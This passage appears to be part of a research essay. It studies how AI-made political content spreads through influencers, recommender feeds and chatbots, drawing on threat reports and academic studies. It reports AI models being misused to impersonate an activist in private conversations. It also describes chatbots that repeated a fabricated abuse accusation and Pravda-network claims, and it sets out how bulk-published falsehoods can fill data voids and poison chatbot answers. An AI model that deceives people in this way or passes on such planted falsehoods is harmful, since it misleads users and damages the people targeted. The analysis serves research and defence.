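Detection could instead be biased toward successful operations, because a story that spreads widely attracts journalists and fact-checkers, who may then trace it to an operation. If investigators find nine of the ten successes, the apparent success rate rises to about 17%. Anthropic began investigating the radio operation after a tip from outside researchers who were already following it. The company also chose its cases for being notable and novel, so they aren't a random sample even of the operations it detected.

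Some campaigns never appear in these reports because their operators don't use a company's hosted model, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic would see their prompts. OpenAI says that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese models on local computers. The autonomous campaigns that The New York Times described in September 2026 also used downloadable Chinese models.

#### Effects outside the public feed

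Public engagement is a poor measure of operations that target a few people, because they can matter without thousands of likes. In the MEK case, operators had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, then used it to hold live conversations with his contacts. Anthropic believes those contacts didn't know they were talking to an AI-assisted account. The United Arab Emirates case included testimony written for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, but Anthropic couldn't confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience.

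OpenAI has acknowledged a similar gap in its assessment of another operation, which ran an X account called Focus Lens News. OpenAI rated the operation's public activity at the low end of Category Two, but said it had too little evidence to judge the impact of the covert activity, which included social engineering.

#### Views without engagement

Shadow Play, a pro-China network in Graphika's report, had at least 30 YouTube channels with a combined 120 million views and 730,000 subscribers. Its roughly 4,500 videos averaged about 27,000 views each. Yet some videos had no comments, and others had comments that probably came from fake accounts.

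Graphika's report doesn't establish whether most of those views were real. If they were, the network reached a large audience without obvious help from an influential person, which would count against version (b). If the operators bought them, the case shows only that view counts are cheap to inflate. CopyCop is also hard to interpret. Its posts received minimal engagement, but the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference judged that the operation had achieved very high visibility.

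View counts can vary widely within smaller campaigns too. When OpenAI revisited the operation behind Newstop Africa, the brand's TikTok channel had about 1,900 followers. One video had 63,300 views and another had 87. OpenAI saw no evidence that people had reshared the operation's videos or that the media had cited them. So the difference had some cause other than a famous sharer, perhaps TikTok's recommender system or purchased views.

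Even if real people watched these videos, they may not have changed their minds, as the 2016 campaign suggests.

#### Owned outlets

State media outlets are run by people and have large audiences, so they meet the definition of human amplifiers. But RT didn't have to be convinced to share a Russian government story. Its success supports version (a), that distribution limits campaigns more than production does, because the same kind of AI-assisted copy spreads much further through an established broadcaster than through new fake accounts. It is much weaker evidence that campaigns succeed by persuading independent people.

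The radio station belongs in the same category as RT, since Wagner created it. The local outlets that repeated its content may be different, and so may the national broadcaster, which received training places in exchange. The Peruvian schools and the editors who accepted the Iranian articles are better examples of independent amplifiers. This distinction matters when generalising from these cases, because a marketing firm or a lone operator can pitch to editors but probably doesn't own a television network.

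### A better comparison

To test the bottleneck claim properly, researchers would need view data for a broad set of campaigns, including ones that investigators discovered late. For each story, they would record how many posts the campaign made, how many real people saw them and how they came across them. A viewer might have followed a fake account, been shown the post by a recommender system, or seen it because a large account shared it. Researchers would put state-owned outlets in a separate group.

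Researchers could then compare stories of similar quality but with different numbers of posts. If amplifiers were a strict bottleneck, a story with 1,000 posts would be no more likely to be picked up by a large account than one with 100, and would get little more total reach. If the number of pickups rose with the number of posts, amplifiers would not be a strict bottleneck. Existing threat reports rarely give enough information to distinguish between these two cases.

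Comparing stories that large accounts shared with stories they ignored would exaggerate the accounts' effect, since people tend to share stories that would have done fairly well anyway. One partial solution is to track views minute by minute and look for a jump right after the share. Another is to measure how well a campaign's new stories spread while an account that often repeats them is offline for an unrelated reason, which would show what the campaign could achieve without that account.

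Researchers would also need data on beliefs to test version (c), the claim that extra AI content has almost no effect without high-reach humans. They could adapt Eady and colleagues' method and survey people whose only exposure came from small fake accounts, before and after they saw the posts. They would need a large sample to detect small changes, and a comparison group with similar politics and habits.

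Information about the reach of AI-written posts is split between AI developers, which can match some posts to the prompts that produced them, and platforms, which know who saw the posts and by what route. Anthropic already shares account names, web domains and other indicators with platforms to help them find and remove campaigns. If platforms counted views before deleting the accounts, the companies could also work out how many people each AI-written post reached.

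## Who carries AI-made content to large audiences?

The threat reports cover only material traced to an influence operation. A lot of AI-made political content comes from ordinary users, comedians and campaign staff, and researchers can study how it spreads without knowing who made it or why. Their samples can therefore be much larger and include people who share the content for their own reasons.

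### AI-made falsehoods from smaller accounts

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) analyzed 82,076 misleading posts that appeared on X between January 2023 and January 2025. Each had a Community Note, a user-written correction that X shows to everyone only if raters with differing views find it helpful. The study used a language model to identify 6,024 posts (7.3%) that the notes described as AI-generated.

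On average, the AI-made posts got 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other misleading posts. They still got 12% more views, 16% more reposts and 19% more likes when the researchers controlled for the post's topic, tone, believability, harmfulness, media type and month, and for the account's follower count, number of accounts followed, age and verification. Yet the AI-made posts tended to come from smaller accounts, with an average of 596,041 followers compared with 881,884 for the others.

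This seems to count against version (b) of the claim, that high-reach humans are the main way past the distribution limit. But an account with 596,041 followers still has a large audience, and a few very large accounts pull both averages up, so neither describes a typical author.

The way posts entered the sample could also have produced some of the AI advantage. A celebrity's false post will probably get a note however far it spreads, whereas a small account's may get one only after it has spread widely. Suppose that AI-made and other posts spread equally well, and that large accounts always get 500,000 views, while small accounts usually get 1,000 but occasionally get 1 million. If notes appear only on posts with more than 100,000 views, the sample will include only the small accounts' rare hits. Now suppose that half of the AI-made posts with notes came from small accounts, but only a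 quarter of the others did. The AI-made posts would average 750,000 views and the others 625,000, a 20% advantage created entirely by how the posts were selected.

Controlling for follower count should correct for this, but the regression appears to use raw follower counts, with a standard deviation of about 7 million. On that scale, accounts with 1,000 and 100,000 followers look almost identical. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from selection, but estimating how much would require data on posts that never got a note.

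Even if AI-made posts do spread better, version (b) is about who carries a post, not who writes it. The AI-made posts averaged 2.8 million views, nearly five times the average follower count of the accounts that posted them. For the other posts, the ratio was a little over two. Some people see a post more than once, but many of the views must have come from people who didn't follow those accounts. Either other accounts reshared the posts or X's recommender showed them to strangers. Drolsbach and colleagues counted reposts but did not analyse who made them, so their results fit either explanation.

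### A few accounts post most of it

In *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied AI-made content whether or not it was misleading. They ran detection software on 24.7 million posts from July to September 2024 about the US presidential election. The software classified about 1.4% of the texts and 12% of the images as AI-generated. About 3% of the users who shared AI text accounted for 80% of that text, and about 10% of the users who shared AI images accounted for 80% of those images.

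The figures for text are uncertain because AI text was so rare. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written posts, about 240,000 of the roughly 340,000 posts it flagged would be false positives. The most active accounts would also have the most false positives, which would make AI text look concentrated even if it weren't. A 1% error rate would affect the image figures much less, because the detector flagged 12% of images.

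Similar patterns appeared before generative AI among supersharers, people who post or reshare a very large share of all items of some kind, whatever the size of their following. Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues (2019), in *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, matched 16,442 accounts to American voter records and found that 0.1% of them made about 80% of the shares from fake news sites. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, did the same for 2020 with 664,391 voters and traced 80% of the shares to 2,107 people.

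Chen and colleagues concluded that the sharing of AI-made content seemed less concentrated than the sharing of fake news. However, they measured concentration only among people who had shared AI-made content, whereas the fake news studies measured it among everyone in the panel, including the many who had shared no fake news. The difference largely disappears when both calculations include everyone.

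| Content | Accounts behind about 80% of it | Share of everyone studied |
|---|---|---|
| Fake news links, 2016 (Grinberg and colleagues) | About 16 of 16,442 | 0.1% |
| Fake news links, 2020 (Baribi-Bartov and colleagues) | 2,107 of 664,391 | 0.3% |
| AI-written posts, 2024 (Chen and colleagues) | About 5,100 of 3.1 million | 0.2% |
| AI-made images, 2024 (Chen and colleagues) | About 8,800 of 3.1 million | 0.3% |

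The groups still differ because the 2024 sample contains only people who posted about the election, while the voter panels include people who only occasionally liked a post. The heavy sharers of AI images made up about 2% of people who posted any image in 2024.

All of these percentages count posts, and an account can post constantly without reaching many people. Chen and colleagues therefore ranked users by an index that is high only if a user has many AI-made posts that each got many retweets. The top 1% came to 175 accounts for text and 128 for images. Software that scores automation rated these accounts as more bot-like than other sharers. The supersharers of 2020 seem to have been mostly people, since Baribi-Bartov and colleagues estimated that no more than about 7% were bots. The supersharers' average age was 58, and 59% were women.

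### Followers, volume and authority

People often use "influential" to mean that an account has a large following, that it posts a great deal, or that its owner has authority, so others act on what they say. A human amplifier needs a large following. Supersharers post a great deal, but few of them have many followers. According to the *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), the median supersharer had 1,148 followers, which is seven times the panel's median of 163 but far fewer than a celebrity has.

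The average supersharer posted 2.8 links to fake news sites a day. For a supersharer with the median 1,148 followers, that gives about 3,200 potential exposures a day. An account with a million followers provides as many by sharing one link as that supersharer does in ten months. Together, the 2,107 supersharers would produce nearly 7 million potential exposures a day, about as many as seven accounts with a million followers sharing one link each. The true total is probably higher, because a few supersharers must have had far more followers than the median.

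Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that only 5.2% of the panel followed a supersharer, but 22% of the heaviest consumers of fake news did. Supersharers supplied about a quarter of the fake news available to their average follower. They are therefore effective at supplying more fake news to people who already consume a lot of it, but not at reaching new people. On the Breakout Scale, content that circulates only among existing consumers of fake news would stay in Category One.

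Supersharers may still matter to someone mass-producing content, because they are unusually willing to share other people's posts. Three-quarters of the average supersharer's tweets were retweets, compared with a third for the panel. In the earlier model of a campaign, supersharers would be much more likely than a celebrity to share any given post, but would bring it far fewer views.

#### The images of the 2020 election

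Matatov, Naaman and Amir (2022), *Stop the [Image] Steal* shows the gap between sharing and reach for images used on Twitter to promote false claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. It covers the 40 most popular images, each with more than 1,000 shares. Accounts with at most 5,000 followers made 88.3% of the shares, but this alone does not show that they brought the images to most of the audience.

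Matatov and colleagues also published the number of shares by accounts of different sizes, which allows a rough estimate of who supplied the audience. The estimates in the table below are each group's number of shares multiplied by a typical follower count, such as about 32,000 for accounts with 10,000 to 100,000 followers.

| Followers | Share of all shares | Estimated share of potential exposures |
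|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 88.3% | 19% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 6.0% | 11% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Over 100,000 | 0.2% | 25% |

Accounts with more than 10,000 followers made fewer than 6% of the shares but supplied about 70% of the potential exposures. The exact figures depend on the typical values used. The estimate counts a person once for every account they follow that shared an image, and it assumes that followers of large and small accounts were equally likely to see a post. These limitations seem unlikely to reverse the result.

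The estimate supports version (b), but with less famous amplifiers than the slogan suggests. Accounts with tens of thousands of followers made the biggest contribution. They accounted for 7,051 shares, compared with 16 for accounts with more than a million followers. A campaign therefore has far more potential amplifiers than celebrities alone.

Sharing by small accounts may also have depended on large ones. The most popular image appeared in only 11 original tweets, but people promoting the fraud claims retweeted it more than 10,000 times. If a large account posted or retweeted one of those 11, many of the small accounts may have found the image through that account, as in the earlier resharing model.

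None of the 40 images was a manipulated photograph. Many were genuine pictures with a misleading description, and 16 contained only text. So this campaign spread widely without the kind of fabrication that AI makes easy. Accounts with under 1,000 followers also played a larger role in spreading images presented as photographic evidence of fraud than in spreading other images. Matatov and colleagues suggested that popular users may have feared a ban or damage to their reputation. If so, it could be harder to get them to share a realistic AI fake than a vague insinuation.

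#### Authority without followers

Authority can make up for a small audience. A health minister with 3,000 followers who repeats a false claim about a vaccine may change policy, and journalists will report it. The Russian operatives who posed as a Peruvian education authority needed no followers, because schools act on instructions from such a body. Measures based on reposts and follower counts don't account for authority, so they would underrate the minister's influence.

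### Why people pass it on

Most people who amplify false or AI-made content aren't working for anyone. In the 2016 panel, Grinberg and colleagues estimated that when a political source matching people's politics appeared in their feeds, they shared it at about the same rate whether it was fake or genuine. Agreement seems to have mattered more than accuracy, though the data don't show whether people believed the stories or shared them out of loyalty to their side.

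Audiences can also influence amplifiers. In *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election*, Bovet and Makse (2019) analysed 30 million tweets with links to news outlets and tried to infer who influenced whom. They found that the most influential accounts sharing traditional centre and left-leaning news drove the activity of Hillary Clinton's supporters, while the activity of Donald Trump's supporters drove that of the top fake news spreaders. Inferring causes from such data is difficult, and a news event could prompt both groups to tweet. But it is plausible that many large accounts repeat what their followers are already excited about. An operator could exploit this by impersonating followers, which is much easier than impersonating a celebrity.

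Some people may share AI-made content without believing it. Drolsbach and colleagues used a language model to classify posts. It rated 77% of the AI-made posts as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others, and classed AI-made posts as entertainment nearly twice as often. An obviously fake video can still be funny or flattering, so it is hard to treat reposts as a measure of deception.

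#### Mistakes

Other amplifiers share content without checking its accuracy. For UNESCO, researchers at Bowling Green State University surveyed 500 content creators in 45 countries, all with more than 1,000 followers, and interviewed 20 of them. The creators typically had good intentions, according to BGSU (2024), but 62% said they did not check accuracy before sharing (UN Geneva, 2024).

United Nations University's *Behind the Screens* found that 41.6% of the creators surveyed used likes and views as a sign of a source's credibility. This supports the earlier suggestion that fake engagement could win over amplifiers even if the public never noticed it. The survey doesn't establish how often this happens. It relied on what creators reported about themselves, and someone with 1,000 followers may work quite differently from someone with 5 million and a staff.

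#### Income

Creators who earn money from attention have a reason to share whatever attracts it. Chen and colleagues found that 83% of the accounts that were best at spreading AI images subscribed to X Premium, the highest rate of the four groups they compared. Subscribers get priority in replies and searches and can qualify for payments from X based on engagement. These accounts may therefore have subscribed to earn money, but a campaigner who only wants to be seen would also have a reason to subscribe. Priority placement may also partly explain why these accounts were so good at spreading AI images.

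### Renting a commentator

A campaign can also pay for an amplifier directly. In September 2024, US prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with conspiring to launder money and to act as unregistered foreign agents. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company*, RT sent a Tennessee company about $9.7 million between October 2023 and August 2024, nearly 90% of what it received. The company, Tenet Media, published videos by American political commentators.

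The U.S. Department of Justice indictment describes two commentators with more than 2.4 million and 1.3 million YouTube subscribers. Tenet's founders hired them to make videos under their own names for their existing audiences. Prosecutors allege that the founders and the RT employees told them the money came from a fictitious private investor called Eduard Grigoriann. One commentator's contract paid $400,000 a month plus a $100,000 signing bonus, and the other's paid $100,000 per video, according to CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions*. ABC News' *Right-wing influencers were duped to work for covert Russian influence operation* notes that prosecutors did not accuse the influencers of wrongdoing. The charges are allegations, and both defendants were at large when prosecutors announced them.

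If the allegations are true, someone with a large budget thought that established commentators were worth far more than anonymous accounts. But the results look modest for the price. Tenet posted nearly 2,000 videos, which got more than 16 million views on YouTube, or about 8,000 views per video at roughly 60 cents per view. The average includes hundreds of videos that one of the RT employees posted or had the company post, and it leaves out views on TikTok, Instagram and X. Even so, about 8,000 views per video is low compared with 2.4 million subscribers.

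One likely reason is that the videos belonged to Tenet, a new company with its own channels. Hiring a famous person doesn't automatically bring their followers to a different channel. In the Indonesian vaccination experiment, by contrast, celebrities let researchers post from the celebrities' accounts. The invented example in which one hired influencer replaced 20,000 posts assumed the same kind of access.

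RT also had limited control over the videos it paid for, whereas an AI persona would have followed the script but had no audience. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, one of the RT employees asked a Tenet founder to blame Ukraine and the United States. The Department of Justice acknowledges that the videos did not all express the same views, but considers most of them consistent with Russia's aim of amplifying divisions in the US.

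### When a president presses share

Sometimes an amplifier shares AI-made content without prompting from its makers. In February 2025 Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video that showed Gaza as a luxury resort with a giant golden statue of Trump. The film-makers behind it, Solo Avital and Ariel Vromen, said they had meant it as satire. Vromen had posted it on Instagram earlier that month and removed it after a few hours. Trump's post made the video available to his millions of followers, and news organisations around the world showed it to many more people.

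Trump also shared an AI video in October 2025, on the day of the "No Kings" protests against his administration. It showed him in a crown, flying a fighter jet and dropping brown sludge on demonstrators. An X account that makes pro-Trump videos had already posted it. Both clips show how much a single share can add to a video's audience, and that the person sharing a video can have a different purpose from its maker.

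These two videos are weaker evidence about what an unknown creator can expect. People remember them because Trump chose them from a very large number of AI clips about him, most of which nobody prominent ever shared. Cheap video tools probably made the choice easier, since a politician who wants an insulting or flattering clip can now find one on almost any subject within hours. If so, a larger supply of clips makes it more likely that someone prominent will share one of them, but it hardly improves any one creator's odds.

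### Amplifiers who use AI themselves

So far, people have spread the content that AI made. Someone who already has an audience can make content with AI and spread it themselves. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) studied 995,629 LinkedIn posts of at least 50 words, published between June 2025 and February 2026. They used a detector that scores each text from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI seems to have written or edited it.

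The study found that, among posts by the same person, a score 0.1 higher went with 1.5% more engagement (reactions and comments). This implies roughly 16% more engagement for a score of 1 than for a score of 0. Accounting for ten features of the posts removed nearly all of the association. Length explained the most, followed by links, which were less common in AI-assisted posts and went with lower engagement. Readers therefore don't seem to have preferred AI prose as such, and AI may simply make long posts easier to write.

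Wu and colleagues also split each person's posting history in half. The table shows what happened to people whose use of AI rose, barely changed or fell.

| Average AI score | Engagement per post | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Rose by at least 0.1 | +5.6% | +10.7% |
| Changed by less than 0.02 | +1.9% | −5.7% |
| Fell by at least 0.1 | −6.4% | +4.5% |

For the first group, the two gains combine to about 17% more total engagement. But people who cut back on AI also posted more often, so AI probably wasn't the only reason for the extra posts. Somebody who starts to take LinkedIn seriously might adopt AI, post more and choose better subjects at the same time. The detector is also imprecise, since it put about 7% of pre-ChatGPT posts in its most AI-like class.

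The study didn't measure views or shares, and it didn't test whether people with large followings gained more than others. LinkedIn is also an unusual place for politics, and the heaviest AI users there wrote about politics less than the lightest users. Still, even a small proportional gain can add many views for someone who is already popular. If a commentator's posts average 100,000 views, AI that saves enough time for one more post a month adds 100,000 views a month. A new fake account that gets 5 views per post would need 20,000 posts a month to match that.

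## Can feeds, chatbots or private conversation replace the influential human?

That comparison assumes the fake account keeps getting 5 views per post. On TikTok it may do much better, because the recommender system shows people videos from accounts they don't follow. Chatbots can also spread a false claim by repeating it to anyone who asks about it, and an AI persona can talk to people privately. If any of these routes works well enough, a campaign can win an audience without a high-reach human, and version (b) of the claim fails.

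### Feeds

Platforms keep the details of their recommender systems secret, but the general method is simple. The system predicts how users will respond to a video, shows it to a small audience, and then shows it to more people if the first viewers watch to the end, like it or comment.

Suppose every new video gets 200 views, and in each round the system promotes one video in ten to an audience ten times as large.

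| Round | Views in this round | Chance that a video gets there | Expected views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100% | 200 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 1% | 200 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 5 | 2,000,000 | 0.01% | 200 |

The average video gets 1,000 views, although 90% of videos stop at 200. An operator who posts 10,000 videos can expect 10 million views and has a 63% chance that at least one video reaches the last round. This strategy resembles the earlier campaign to get a celebrity share, except that ordinary viewers' reactions decide which posts spread. Small improvements in quality matter more here because a video must pass four tests in a row. Raising the pass rate for each test from 10% to 12% doubles a video's chance of reaching the last round.

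The cost per view could be very low. The New York Times' *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) quotes an estimate of $1 to $3 to generate one AI avatar video. At 1,000 views per video, that is 0.1 to 0.3 cents per view, while RT's funding of Tenet Media came to roughly 60 cents per YouTube view. The pass rates are made up, and they would fall if many operators flooded the same feeds, since people watch a limited number of videos a day.

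#### AI videos in search results

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates platforms, measured how often such videos appear in search results. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags, such as #trump, #health and #history, from Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. Two people independently checked the top 30 results of each search for AI imagery. About a quarter of the TikTok results and far fewer of the Instagram results contained some.

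Accounts that specialise in AI content had posted 121 of the 140 different AI videos the researchers found on TikTok. The researchers examined 153 accounts in all and called the specialists "Agentic AI Accounts". An account qualified if its ten most recent posts all consisted of AI imagery. A person using a video generator could also meet that standard, so the label doesn't establish that AI agents ran the accounts. The researchers think the accounts' owners post in bulk to discover what the platform's algorithms reward.

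The study shows that mass producers can reach people who never asked for AI content, but not that TikTok favours them. If a quarter of recent videos with those hashtags were AI-made, a search tool that ignored how videos were made would produce the same result, and Stanusch and colleagues found no strong link between AI content and a video's position in the results. They studied search results because each person's feed depends on their viewing history, so the proportion of AI videos in ordinary feeds could be quite different.

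#### Fake Trump supporters and weeping soldiers

The Times investigation found at least 304 TikTok accounts that posted videos of AI-generated Trump supporters between January and April 2026. Several clusters of accounts shared the same captions, faces and sound effects. In one set of videos, a blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all told viewers that Trump supporters had just made a friend. One account changed its avatar's appearance six times in 37 videos, possibly to suit different audiences.

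Several of the accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. Nobody has established who created the accounts. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts, found no sign of a covert influence operation and concluded that they belonged to spammers seeking engagement. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that educates people about AI, thought the accounts were meant to create a synthetic consensus.

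Spammers have also reached large audiences elsewhere. PolitiFact found at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mainly posted AI videos of American service members, many of them in tears, during the 2026 war with Iran. Together the accounts had just over 174,000 followers, but their fake military videos had 24.9 million views. Maldita.es (2026), a Spanish fact-checking organisation, investigated TikTok accounts that posted AI videos of protests that never happened, and some of the videos reached 4 million views. The motive seemed to be mostly money. Some of the accounts had posted about babies or psychics before finding that political falsehoods won them more followers, and some attacked every candidate in the same election.

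That flexibility may explain much of their success. A spammer can drop any subject the recommender doesn't promote, but an influence operation has a particular message to push. If viewers prefer weeping soldiers to complaints about Moldova's president, the spammer can switch to soldiers, while a Russian operator still has to attack the president. High view counts for political spam therefore probably overstate what a campaign with a fixed aim could achieve in the same feeds.

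Some operators mix AI with hired people. *Paid actors, AI writing* (Tani, 2026) describes "ghost creators", whose nearly identical videos attacking Democrats have reached millions of viewers. An actor who reads an AI-written script gives a video a human face and voice, but doesn't need a following.

#### Operation Overload

The evidence about a state-aligned operation is less clear. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, Gilbert's article for WIRED, summarises research by the software company CheckFirst and the non-profit Reset Tech on Operation Overload, another name for Matryoshka, the Russian bot network behind the fake celebrity videos. The operation made 230 different pieces of content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in the eight months to May 2025, so its monthly output nearly quadrupled. Free AI tools produced most of the later material. When the operation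 first appeared on TikTok, videos from 13 accounts got 3 million views before the platform demoted the accounts.

ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025) gives reason to doubt that an average of about 230,000 views per new account shows a feed replacing an influencer. ISD (the Institute for Strategic Dialogue), a think tank that tracks influence campaigns, identified more than 60 of the operation's TikTok accounts, including one that posed as a Euronews journalist and had nearly 300,000 views. Some accounts had more likes than views, and one post had nearly ten times as many likes as views. ISD took this as a sign of fake engagement, since people normally see a video before liking it. Another account posted twice and got no views.

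ISD concluded that bots probably drove most or all of the operation's measurable engagement on TikTok and X. It could not directly tell real views from fake ones, so some of the 3 million may have been genuine, but buying them all would have been cheap. In one of StratCom COE's tests of commercial manipulation, €252 bought 206,234 views, 17,442 fake comments and 200 likes. PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises* reports a price of €10 for 156,083 views on X. At that rate, 3 million views would cost less than €200.

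The operators didn't rely on feeds alone. They had hundreds of AI-made videos and their own bots, but they still tried to recruit human amplifiers. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts more than 700 emails to media organisations and fact-checkers since September 2024. Gilbert's figure of up to 170,000 seems to count each email once per recipient, with roughly 240 recipients per email. The emails linked to the fakes and asked whether they were real. According to the researchers, the operators hoped that a real news outlet would publish the material, even with the word "FAKE" across it.

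#### Ranking or sharing?

None of these investigations distinguishes views due to the recommender system from views due to human sharing. But an account's follower count limits how many views could have come from its own audience. The avatar that Trump reposted had more than 51,000 TikTok followers. If a video from an account that size gets 500,000 views and each follower watches once, followers supply about 10% of them. The rest must come from recommendations, searches, people passing the video on, or bots.

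The PolitiFact accounts had about 143 views per follower, summed over many videos. Followers alone could have produced that total if each account had posted 143 videos and every follower had watched them all. But real followers don't watch everything, and the accounts must have started with no followers, so strangers almost certainly supplied a large part of the views, though the exact proportion is unknown.

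Human sharing also affects ranking. Stanusch and colleagues found that TikTok users sent AI videos to other people about 1.15 times as often as other videos. Each share brings some views directly, and it may also lead the recommender to show the video to more strangers. If so, even a complete record of where viewers came from would miss part of sharing's effect. The same problem applies to the avatar Trump reposted, since a president's attention can bring new followers and searches that last long after the repost.

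Coordinated accounts can try to start this process artificially. Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* describes AI videos that coordinated amplification helped push past 25 million views within days. Alethea sells protection against such threats, and it's unclear from the total how many of the views were real.

Feeds are nevertheless the best counterexample to version (b). Bots or famous sharers are unlikely to account for most of the views of every AI-generated soldier, avatar and invented protest. Feeds also support version (a), that distribution limits campaigns more than production does, because most videos in a feed still reach few people. The ranking system and a video's first few hundred viewers determine whether it gets an audience, in place of an influential human.

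### Chatbots and search

A chatbot can pick up a false claim from its training data or from a web search it runs to answer a question, which is much faster. In October 2026 a Russian video went from an unknown account on X to the answers of major AI products in under a day.

#### The Talarico video

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, taught at Rhodes Middle School in San Antonio from 2011 to 2013, and Zyon Lewis was one of his pupils. *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on several researchers' findings, reports that somebody opened an X account in Lewis's name in September 2026. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, the account posted two videos in which a man who said he was Lewis accused Talarico of sexually assaulting him in 2012.

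About 15 marketing bots reposted the accusation, making it look as if people were already interested. Larger political accounts then spread it, including one with more than 185,000 followers. Darren Linvill, who had co-led the Clemson study of Storm-1516's invented stories about Zelenskyy, examined how the material spread. YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026) attributes the best-known audience figure, more than 850,000 views in 24 hours, to Alethea. X suspended the account.

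The real Lewis told Lead Stories that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). Graphika concluded with high confidence that Storm-1516 had made the videos, which it considered very likely deepfakes. Clemson and ISD also attributed them to Storm-1516, which had used almost the same script two years earlier against Tim Walz, another Democratic candidate who had been a teacher.

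The morning after the videos appeared, NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and AI Overview, the summary above Google's search results, all repeated the false claim. The sources AI Overview cited didn't mention any such accusation. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, by Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's centre on foreign influence, argues that AI has become a way to distribute propaganda as well as to make it, and that a chatbot's answer carries more authority than a stranger's post.

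Brandt also suggests that chatbots can help such content reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. The case doesn't establish this, because nobody has published how many people asked chatbots about the story. Someone who asks whether a candidate faces an abuse accusation has probably heard about one already. If 1% of the 850,000 views led someone to ask a chatbot, and half of those people got a false answer, the chatbots would have misled about 4,250 people. Those answers would have confirmed the story for part of its existing audience, which may strengthen belief a lot but adds little reach.

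AI Overview could spread the accusation further, since it appears without anyone choosing to consult a chatbot. It would reach new people if it mentioned the accusation to voters who had only searched for Talarico's name, but NewsGuard's question doesn't test whether it does.

Human amplifiers also came first in this case. The bots and the larger accounts spread the story on the first day, before NewsGuard ran its test. It isn't clear how many of the 850,000 views came from the larger accounts, or how many were fake.

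#### Data voids

A data void is a topic on which little reliable information exists, so a search returns whatever else is available. Breaking news often creates one. For some hours after the video appeared, people could find the accusation online but no authoritative rebuttal. Brandt thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from this without specifically planning to.

Other operators may be more deliberate. The Pravda network is a group of nearly 300 pro-Kremlin websites that pose as news outlets. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. It suggested that the network was "grooming" language models by publishing falsehoods in bulk so that they end up in training data or search results.

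*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a research note in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested this explanation. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Five questions came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned widely debunked claims, and five closely matched obscure details in Pravda stories. The researchers asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

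Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 34 answers (8%), nearly all of them from Copilot. Four of those answers used the links to support a falsehood. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or tied to disinformation, but about a third presented the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports.

All 34 answers with Pravda links were responses to the NewsGuard questions or the obscure ones. Alyukov and colleagues argued that successful grooming would have produced such links across all kinds of question, so data voids were the better explanation. They also thought NewsGuard's figure was too high, partly because NewsGuard had counted some answers in which the chatbot flagged the claim as disinformation.

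Their result makes it unlikely that the Pravda network had changed what chatbots said about well-covered subjects. But grooming and data voids can work together. Suppose a chatbot reads the ten most relevant pages before it answers. Eleven copies of a false story may never make the top ten if reputable outlets have published 1,000 articles on the subject, but they can fill all ten places if nobody else has written about it. A network that invents obscure stories and publishes them in bulk creates its own voids. If this strategy worked, we would expect links to appear only for obscure questions. The researchers acknowledge that people may create some voids artificially.

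Decode39's *Claude's propaganda blind spot and the fake Meloni quotes* reports a possible example of a chatbot filling the influential human's role. A Russian operation invented a Human Rights Watch finding that 450 Ukrainians died each month while crossing the Tisza River to avoid the draft, and 11 Pravda sites spread it. NewsGuard found that Claude repeated the claim. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 deaths across all of the country's borders in four years.

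Chatbots are the one route on which volume can help even if no human reads the posts, and the route suits AI production well. Gilbert cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, that Russian networks publish at least 3 million AI-generated articles a year. The weakness is demand, since Alyukov and colleagues point out that the route works only if a user asks a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards then fail. Few people will ask about draft dodgers in the Tisza unless somebody has already told them the story.

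#### After the fact-checks

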